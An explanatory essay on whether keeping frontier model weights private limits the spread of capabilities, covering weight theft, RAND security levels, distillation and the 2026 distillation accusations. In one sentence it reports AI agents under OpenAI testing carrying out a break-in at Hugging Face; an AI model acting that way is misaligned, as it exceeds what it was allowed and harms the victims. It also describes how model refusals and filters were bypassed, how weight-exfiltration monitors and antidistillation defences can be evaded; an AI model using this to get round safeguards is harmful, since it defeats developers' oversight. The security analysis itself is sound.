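Frontier models don't fit on ordinary computers. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up two terabytes of memory, which requires at least fifteen of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes each. This stops most individuals from running such a model, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent the chips from cloud providers by the hour.

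Running a model costs far less than training one. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, and cited a figure of $78 million for training GPT-4. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The holder's hardware still limits how much they can do at once. Searching all the world's major software for flaws would require running many copies of a model, but a project that needs only a few good answers could use just one.

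A stolen weight file leaves out some things that the thief would not want. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the filters that block dangerous requests. Those filters are not in the weight file. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5, which is on general sale, would therefore also have those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

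In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, but the hosted models it tried refused to analyse the attacker's commands. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the company then analysed them with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own hardware without such filters. An attacker could also run a stolen model without them.

A stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft. By mid-July, three months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had both Mythos 5 and an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This limits some dangers more than others. Defenders with a newer model may find and repair software flaws before the thief can exploit them with the older one. But a model that could help someone make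 a biological weapon would be just as dangerous two years later, unless medicine and public health had improved enough to counter the threat.

The holder can adjust the stolen model but can't easily train its successor, which takes data, a great deal of compute and expertise in training models. The stolen model would help somewhat with that. Anthropic says Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, and that this has made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A thief with fewer chips and less experienced researchers would probably gain less.

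### How much of the capability lies outside the weights

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the name "non-model gains" to improvements in what an AI system can do that don't come from a better underlying model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI. They describe three types:

- Inference gain comes from spending more compute on each problem, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.
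- Systems gain comes from scaffolding, tools and extra training for a narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something restricted, such as classified data or a list of undisclosed software flaws.

A weight file does not include the tools and other software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability, was a model connected to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Someone who stole only the model would have had to build those tools and connect them. This would not delay a competent group for long, since several outside teams have built their own vulnerability-finding systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without having the weights.

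A government that stole a model might get more out of it than the developer could, by adding its own secrets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. They admit that the gains from such assets are very hard to estimate, because few people have access to the assets.

Performance gains from outside the model, such as better scaffolding or using more tokens, are a more serious problem for the premise that people without the weights can't get the same results. Anyone can apply them to a weaker public model. With a method that combines many attempts at a problem, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone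 can also copy good scaffolding once its design is known.

These are benchmark results, and extra computing can make up for a weaker model only within limits. If a model never produces a correct approach, running it a thousand times doesn't help. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that complex scaffolds may add more to strong models than to weak ones, which favours the case for withholding. Suppose a scaffold doubled every model's success rate. A private model that succeeded 30 per cent of the time would rise to 60 per cent, and a public one would rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so the gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 40.

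Having the weights makes a capability cheaper and easier to get, but for some tasks people without them can get the same results by spending more on a public model. Withholding therefore works best for tasks at which public models fail however long they run. The developer may not know which tasks those are, since it can't test public models with every scaffold that outsiders will later invent.

### Weights that have leaked

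Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. In June two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risks of the release. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

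In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and described it as an old model. RAND cites this leak and another when it says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

LLaMA was much weaker than today's frontier models, so we can learn little from the aftermath of its leak about how dangerous a leak would be now. The aftermath is better evidence of how quickly people put leaked weights to use. Neither leak is evidence of how hard it is to break into a developer's servers, because Meta and Mistral had each given their weights to outsiders.

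### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In the best-known breach of 2026, outsiders gained access to a model but not its weights. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the same report, wrote that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

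Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had extended beyond one vendor's systems (The Next Web, 2026). It also reported revoking the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had gained credentials that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights.

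Restricting the model to selected organisations had failed on the first day, and two weeks is long enough for a malicious user to do harm. But the group could use the model only through Anthropic's service. Once Anthropic knew about the group's access, it could end it, leaving the users with only the answers they had already received. If they had copied the weights, cutting off their access to the service would not have stopped them from using the model.

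A developer that hosts a model may still fail to monitor its use. Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had used those platforms for about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had another model search what they had written, and staff who read the suspicious cases found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could not have done this search if those people had been using a stolen copy of the model, because it would not have had their conversations.

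### What is known about theft

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's private weights. The main public accusation concerns distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six companies based in China had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had those models' weights would have had little reason to run such a campaign, so the campaigns are weak evidence that these six companies did not have them.

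The lack of a confirmed theft is not strong evidence that none has happened. Copying a weight file leaves the original on the developer's server, so there is no missing file to reveal the theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

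A developer that discovers a theft may not have to announce it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a break-in that Hugging Face investigated, and OpenAI acknowledged this five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information about such incidents.

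The weights of a current frontier model have almost certainly not leaked publicly, because thousands of people would have downloaded and discussed them. A secret theft could have happened, since an intelligence agency that used a stolen model quietly might never attract attention.

### How RAND grades the security of weights

RAND grades a developer's security by the kind of attacker it would probably stop. The researchers interviewed about thirty experts, identified 38 types of attack, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. They then listed the measures a developer would need for each of five security levels.

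| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who aim at no one in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations |

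In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a problem for any company that sells hosted access, because hosted access depends on an internet connection.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some believed that the measures for SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others thought impractical or unnecessary. Sella Nevo, who led the study, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small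 groups.

RAND also warns that its estimates of what attackers can do apply to a single operation, and that the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. A developer with a 95 per cent chance of defeating each of 20 independent attempts would have only a 36 per cent chance of defeating them all.

Developers don't publish their security level (SL). The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was one specialist's impression, and the speaker said that no public source stated these levels.

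Public information is mostly about intentions. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on the ASL-3 security standards, which aim to protect weights from theft. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later version of Anthropic's safety policy requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

The security of a developer's weights also depends on the companies whose data centres it uses. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that weights can be no safer than those companies make them, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop a determined spying team at one of them. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was well protected against partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. Outsiders can't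 check whether the essay or the employee is right.

If these estimates are roughly correct, a frontier developer can probably keep its weights from amateurs and most independent hackers. It might stop an insider or a major criminal group, but it can't count on stopping a powerful state that makes the theft a priority. A developer needs something close to SL5 to deny a model to a rival state, but it may need less to keep the model out of general circulation, because a state that steals a valuable model has good reason to keep it secret.

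### Slowing a theft down

Security researchers are also trying to make theft too slow to be worthwhile. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls a server running the model and tries to hide the weights in its ordinary traffic to customers. In their design, a separate trusted machine checks whether the model would really have produced the answers the server sends.

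In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, an attacker had to use less than 0.5 per cent of outgoing traffic to avoid detection. If a developer sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the attacker could copy out less than 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The result covers only this route. It doesn't cover an employee who copies the file directly, and it assumes that the attacker hasn't also taken over the machine that does the checking. Rinberg and colleagues tested models far smaller than frontier models. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could also go faster and hope to finish before anyone reacts.

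A thief who needed 200 days to steal the weights would have a model more than six months old. The developer gains little from protecting the weights once others can get an equally capable model another way, so its security only has to last until then.

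## Distillation, or learning a capability from a model's answers

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the answers of another (the teacher). A developer can keep its weights secure while still giving users answers, but if those answers are enough to rebuild the teacher's capabilities, securing the weights protects much less than it seems to. The third premise of the case for withholding is that the answers are not enough. That premise already looks weak for short tasks with checkable answers, at least when the student starts out as a good model. It has held up better for long tasks, although experiments published in November 2026 have started to undermine it there too.

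### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. The three Google researchers wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned into a small one that needed little enough computing power to serve many users. Google owned both models, so the small model could learn from more than the large model's final answers.

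A model that sorts pictures first gives each option a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of option i, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together but keeps them in the same order.

Suppose the teacher receives a photograph of a car and has to choose between car, truck and carrot.

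| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's scores | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's probabilities at T = 4, early in training | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The ordinary label identifies the picture only as a car, so a truck and a carrot count as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also reflect that cars look more like trucks than like carrots. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities for the wrong options are too small to affect the student's training much, but at 4 they are large enough to do so.

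Training reduces the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. If pᵢ stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and qᵢ for the student's, the mismatch is the cross-entropy

C = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

For the student in the table, C is 0.96. It can't fall below 0.83, its value when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Each training step changes the student's scores in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, so here it raises the score for car (0.165), slightly raises the score for truck (0.045) and lowers the score for carrot (−0.21). Training on the ordinary label would have lowered the score for truck as well.

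A developer that knows the right answers can add a second term:

L = a·T²·C + (1 − a)·C₀

C₀ is the cross-entropy with the true label at a temperature of 1, and the weight a sets the balance between the two terms. The factor T² offsets the effect of softening, which shrinks the training signal by about the same factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they weighted the teacher's probabilities considerably more than the label.

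The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned their shape from the probabilities the large network assigned to 3 when shown other digits.

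### Learning from written answers

Customers of a hosted model seldom see its probabilities. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), many providers used to supply them but have since restricted them because they make copying easier. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes the stronger claim that distillation in the technical sense isn't possible through a commercial service.

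Developers now use the term "distillation" more loosely. They send the teacher questions, keep its written answers, and train the student to predict each word of an answer from the question and the words before it. In the formula above, the word the teacher wrote replaces the teacher's probabilities.

A single word chosen by the teacher carries less information than the full set of probabilities. The teacher in the example would answer "car" about 98 times in 100 and "carrot" about once in 3,000. A student that saw only these answers would need thousands of them to learn what one set of softened probabilities contains. But a written solution to a hard problem can be thousands of words long and show the working, and the student learns from every word.

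Frontier developers openly and routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The disputes are about distilling someone else's model. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

### Distillation as apprenticeship

The laser builders Collins studied could not build a working laser from articles, but many succeeded after visiting a laboratory that had one. Learning from a model's answers is more like visiting the laboratory than reading the articles. The student model learns from thousands of worked examples, on whatever subject its developer chooses, without anyone stating the rules behind them or needing to know them. Polanyi thought people pass on tacit skills in this way, by example and practice.

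This kind of teaching was slow in nuclear weapons work because few people had the skill and each could train only a few others. A hosted model can produce millions of demonstrations at very little cost each. So even if a capability is tacit, meaning that nobody can write down how it works, that does little to keep it from spreading through a model's answers.

Teacher models can also pass on some skill through written notes. In *Artifact Distillation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote notes on how to solve certain kinds of problem, and other models used them without further training. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B's score across four kinds of task rose from 73 to 80 per cent. With the notes, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Sonnet 4.5 on spatial puzzles at 60 per cent of the cost. Shortening the notes could make them less useful, because weaker models sometimes relied on the repetition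 and examples that were cut. All four tasks came from one benchmark and needed only a single answer, so it's unclear from these results whether notes would help with longer work.

Unlike an apprentice, who also tries the work herself and gets corrected, a student model that learns only from finished answers is never trained on its own mistakes.

### What imitation copied in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups trained small models on its answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. Paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which model had written them,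 and judged about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers to be as good or better.

On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the imitators scored no better than before their imitation training, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations did not help. The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13 per cent of the time. After imitation training, it did so 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT itself did when answering a second time. Asked about a technical point in machine learning, one imitator gave an overview, a list and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

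In a narrower experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, then trained the same models on those alone. The scores below are for a standard test of such questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before imitation | After general conversations | After narrow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
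| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow training closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT, while the general training widened the gap. In the same experiment, starting with a better student helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could not make up for a weak base model (the model after general training on text), but that a company with a strong one could easily copy another model's behaviour. The second point has become more important as open-weight base models have improved.

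### A thousand worked examples

By late 2024, the most interesting models to distill from were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That November, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported this in an investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

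In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 hard questions, each paired with reasoning and an answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

| Test (per cent correct) | Before | After | After, with extra thinking time | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
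| MATH500, competition mathematics | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | Not measured |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | Not measured |

The student went from 8 correct answers on the AIME test to 15, or 17 with extra thinking time, while the teacher got 18. The test has only 30 problems, but the student also improved on the other tests.

The student probably did not learn much mathematics in 26 minutes. The grading model marked only 53.6 per cent of the answers in the training set correct, and training on all 59,000 examples instead of the best 1,000 brought no substantial gain. The student probably learned to work at greater length and to check itself, using knowledge it already had. *LIMO* (2025), another study of small training sets, similarly interprets its results as evidence that a few good examples can draw out an ability that a strong base model already has.

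Training on more examples can transfer more of a model's capability. Muennighoff and colleagues also list a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. It scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, against 79.8 per cent for R1.

These results count against the third premise and also affect the first, that the capability depends on the withheld weights. If 1,000 examples are enough to bring out an ability, most of that ability was already in a model that anyone could download. Keeping the teacher private would then protect only the examples, which someone else could write.

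### Why long tasks are harder to copy

Imitation works less well for repairing a large program, which may take an agent hundreds of steps that each depend on the earlier ones, than for a mathematics problem, which ends after one answer. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives the standard reason in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The student trains on the situations that the teacher got into, so once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that its training did not cover and is likely to make another.

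If the student has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent over 10 steps, 63 per cent over 100, and 99 per cent over 500.

A departure doesn't ruin the task if the student can recover. If the student recovered from nine out of ten departures, the probability of an unrecoverable one over 100 steps would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a skilled teacher makes few mistakes, so its answers contain few examples of recovery. Models learn to recover mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task themselves and get a reward when they succeed.

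Reinforcement learning should also help checkable skills spread more easily. If a computer can check an answer, the student's developer can discard the teacher's errors and then let the student practise against the same check. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and says the big gains come from this later practice. Finding software flaws is a long task, but a student can practise it because a test can often confirm that a flaw is real. Practice is much harder in areas such as biology, where checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory.

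Two papers from November 2026 suggest that long tasks are less of an obstacle than this argument implies. The students in *CoT-Proxy* (2026) were already good at reasoning through single problems but weak at long tasks. They got better at them by training only on the teacher's actions, without seeing its reasoning. One explanation is that models often fail at long tasks because they carry out the steps unreliably, not because they reason badly.

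In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student model could consult a stronger closed-weight model during training but not during the test. The student averaged 59.8 per cent across five kinds of task. A version that learned only from its own successes averaged 52.1 per cent, so consulting the stronger model added 7.7 points. In separate programming tests, the student came within 0.3 points of a larger model from the same generation.

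Both experiments used fairly small student models, and catching up with a somewhat larger model falls far short of matching a frontier one. Even so, the results show that it isn't safe to assume distillation will fail to transfer long-horizon skill. The power of distillation is still an open question, as Taboga considered it to be a month earlier.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

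| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence. Technical data about the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and pointed to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic summarised this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies and has long argued for the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

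The figures show how much data the companies collected, but very little about how much it helped them. The best hint is that when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax evidently thought the better answers were worth having. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train its later model Kimi K3.

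The US government took up the accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the official Michael Kratsios wrote in a White House memo that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. China's embassy in Washington called this "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the State Department also told American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

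In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

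They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests measures effort, and a company can put a lot of effort into something that contributes only part of the result.

### Dates in the advisory

The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company collected data from twelve American models to train its own R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies gave.

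DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the later versions. That would explain how newer American models could have contributed, though not why the period ends in mid-2025.

The list does include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before R1. DeepSeek could have trained the original R1 on their answers, but that would not explain how well R1 could reason. According to Taboga, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning and was clearly ahead of the general-purpose models then in wide use. Gudibande and colleagues note that the teacher's ability sets a rough upper limit on what a model can learn by imitation. The obvious teacher for a model like R1 would have been o1, which is not on the agencies' list.

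The claim about Moonshot is more plausible. The agencies say the company took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and Fable 5 was switched off for two of those weeks. That was enough time to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but much too little to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so Moonshot must already have had a strong base model.

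The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teacher models. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot's use of it has no bearing on whether withholding weights works.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

In November 2026 Reuters published its own investigation, based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. An advantage of this evidence is that it comes from Chinese researchers, companies and officials themselves. Alibaba researchers, for example, reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

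A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams with limited computing power because an American model only has to answer a difficult question once, and the team can then keep using the answer. Official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

The review is strong evidence that the practice is common in China, but weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models, because the published examples mostly concern specific skills in smaller models. Reuters wrote that distillation cannot reproduce the full capabilities of a leading model or remove the need for advanced computing power.

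At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told their American counterparts they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, also said distillation campaigns do not fully explain China's progress, and pointed to innovations that Chinese laboratories had published and American researchers had recognised.

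Neither side has quantified how much distillation contributed. A developer could measure this by training the same model twice, once with the teacher's data and once without, as *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* did on a small scale. None of the six companies has a reason to publish such a comparison, and outsiders can't run one.

The difference in resources makes it likely that Chinese developers take some kind of shortcut. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Distillation is one way to do more with less compute, but so are better algorithms and other developers' published methods. The Zyphra essay adds that Chinese developers could hire domestic experts to write good training data, and probably prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier. If so,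 cutting off distillation would raise their costs and slow them somewhat, but would not stop them.

On this evidence, calling distillation "the main reason" overstates its role in R1 and is unproven for later models. The evidence that it made an important contribution is strongest for programming and tool use, where MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated their requests. These skills are close to the ones that make a model good at finding software flaws.

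### Whether safeguards carry over to the student

Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards. But in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT conversations learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did, and that their writing became less toxic as the number of conversations increased.

The most likely explanation is that a student model copies refusals when its training examples contain them. Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT contain many refusals, while programming solutions contain hardly any. A developer that wants only the capability will choose data with few refusals and can remove any that remain. It can also train the student to follow its own rules. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways censors would accept, probably to train its own models to avoid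 such topics.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that skills and dispositions can pass to a student model separately, and that hidden traits pass mainly when the student and its teacher share a base model. A Chinese developer's model does not share a base with Claude, so it probably wouldn't pick up Claude's caution unless the training examples displayed it.

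Filters that run outside the teacher cannot pass to the student, but they can limit what it learns. If Fable 5's filters block a question about attacking a system, no student can train on the answer. Distilling Fable 5 therefore yields less than stealing its weights, which are the same as those of the less restricted Mythos 5. This protection is incomplete because the ability to attack software overlaps with the ability to understand and repair it. A student that learns to repair software from Fable 5 may be able to use that skill in attacks, without Fable 5's filters to block them. The student's developer may add safeguards, but users can remove them if the developer publishes the weights.

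### How well defences work

Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to Reuters, so a developer's legal protection depends largely on its terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country. Developers can also look for and ban accounts with suspicious patterns of use, show customers less of the model's reasoning, or alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training.

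Anthropic has built systems to detect distillation, tightened its checks on some kinds of account, and shares information with other developers and cloud companies. Detection helps, but it can come late. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in that campaign. The White House has promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate.

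OpenAI and Anthropic already give customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Taboga points out that this raises the cost of distillation but not of ordinary use. Summaries should make mathematical ability harder to distill, since Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student on full reasoning. But *CoT-Proxy* found that a student can learn long tasks without any of the teacher's reasoning, and an agent's actions are harder to hide than its reasoning because customers pay for the actions.

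Libon and colleagues studied a defence of the third kind, antidistillation sampling, which slightly changes the teacher's choice of words to favour those likely to harm a student's training. In the original test, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's own by 20 per cent. That test assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer. Against attackers with more access who made a little more effort, the protection at the milder settings fell to a few per cent.

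The experiment used small models and school-level mathematics, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models. But any defence that makes answers worse also affects honest customers, who will ask again when they get a bad one. The developer has to allow them enough queries for this, and an attacker can use the same allowance. Libon and colleagues found that this allowance was enough to undo nearly all of the protection at the stronger settings. They warn that relying on such a defence may leave a developer worse off than having none, because the developer may stop looking for a better one.

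The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend altering answers only for customers whom the developer suspects of distillation. This spares most honest users, but distillers who escape detection still get unaltered answers. A customer who is wrongly suspected may also get subtly worse answers without knowing it.

Limiting who can use the model at all is a surer defence, but the developer would have to do it from the start. According to the agencies, Moonshot got useful data from Fable 5 within about five weeks of its launch.

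## Independent replication by other developers

Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly and bans every distiller, a rival can reach the same capability by training its own model. The fourth premise of the case for withholding is that nobody who would release the capability widely will train such a model soon. Since 2019 the best-equipped rivals have usually caught up within months, so the premise depends heavily on whether they then publish what they have built.

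### What a rival needs

To replicate a model, a developer needs compute, data, ideas about how to train it, and people who can make a very large training run work. Data was a fairly small obstacle for the early language models, because most of the text came from the public internet. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates that the raw training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $660,000 to collect, a small fraction of what the computing cost.

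Ideas spread mainly through publication. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but described the model in a paper in May 2020. Four months earlier, OpenAI researchers had reported that language models improve predictably as developers add weights, data and compute.

Withholding a model's weights does not stop researchers from taking their skills to other developers. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI in October 2019 for DeepMind, which began scaling up language models soon afterwards. Former OpenAI staff, including Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021.

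Some of the skill needed to train large models is also built into free software. A model of GPT-3's size doesn't fit on one chip, and splitting it efficiently across hundreds takes specialist knowledge. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed handle much of that work, and several of the groups that followed OpenAI used them.

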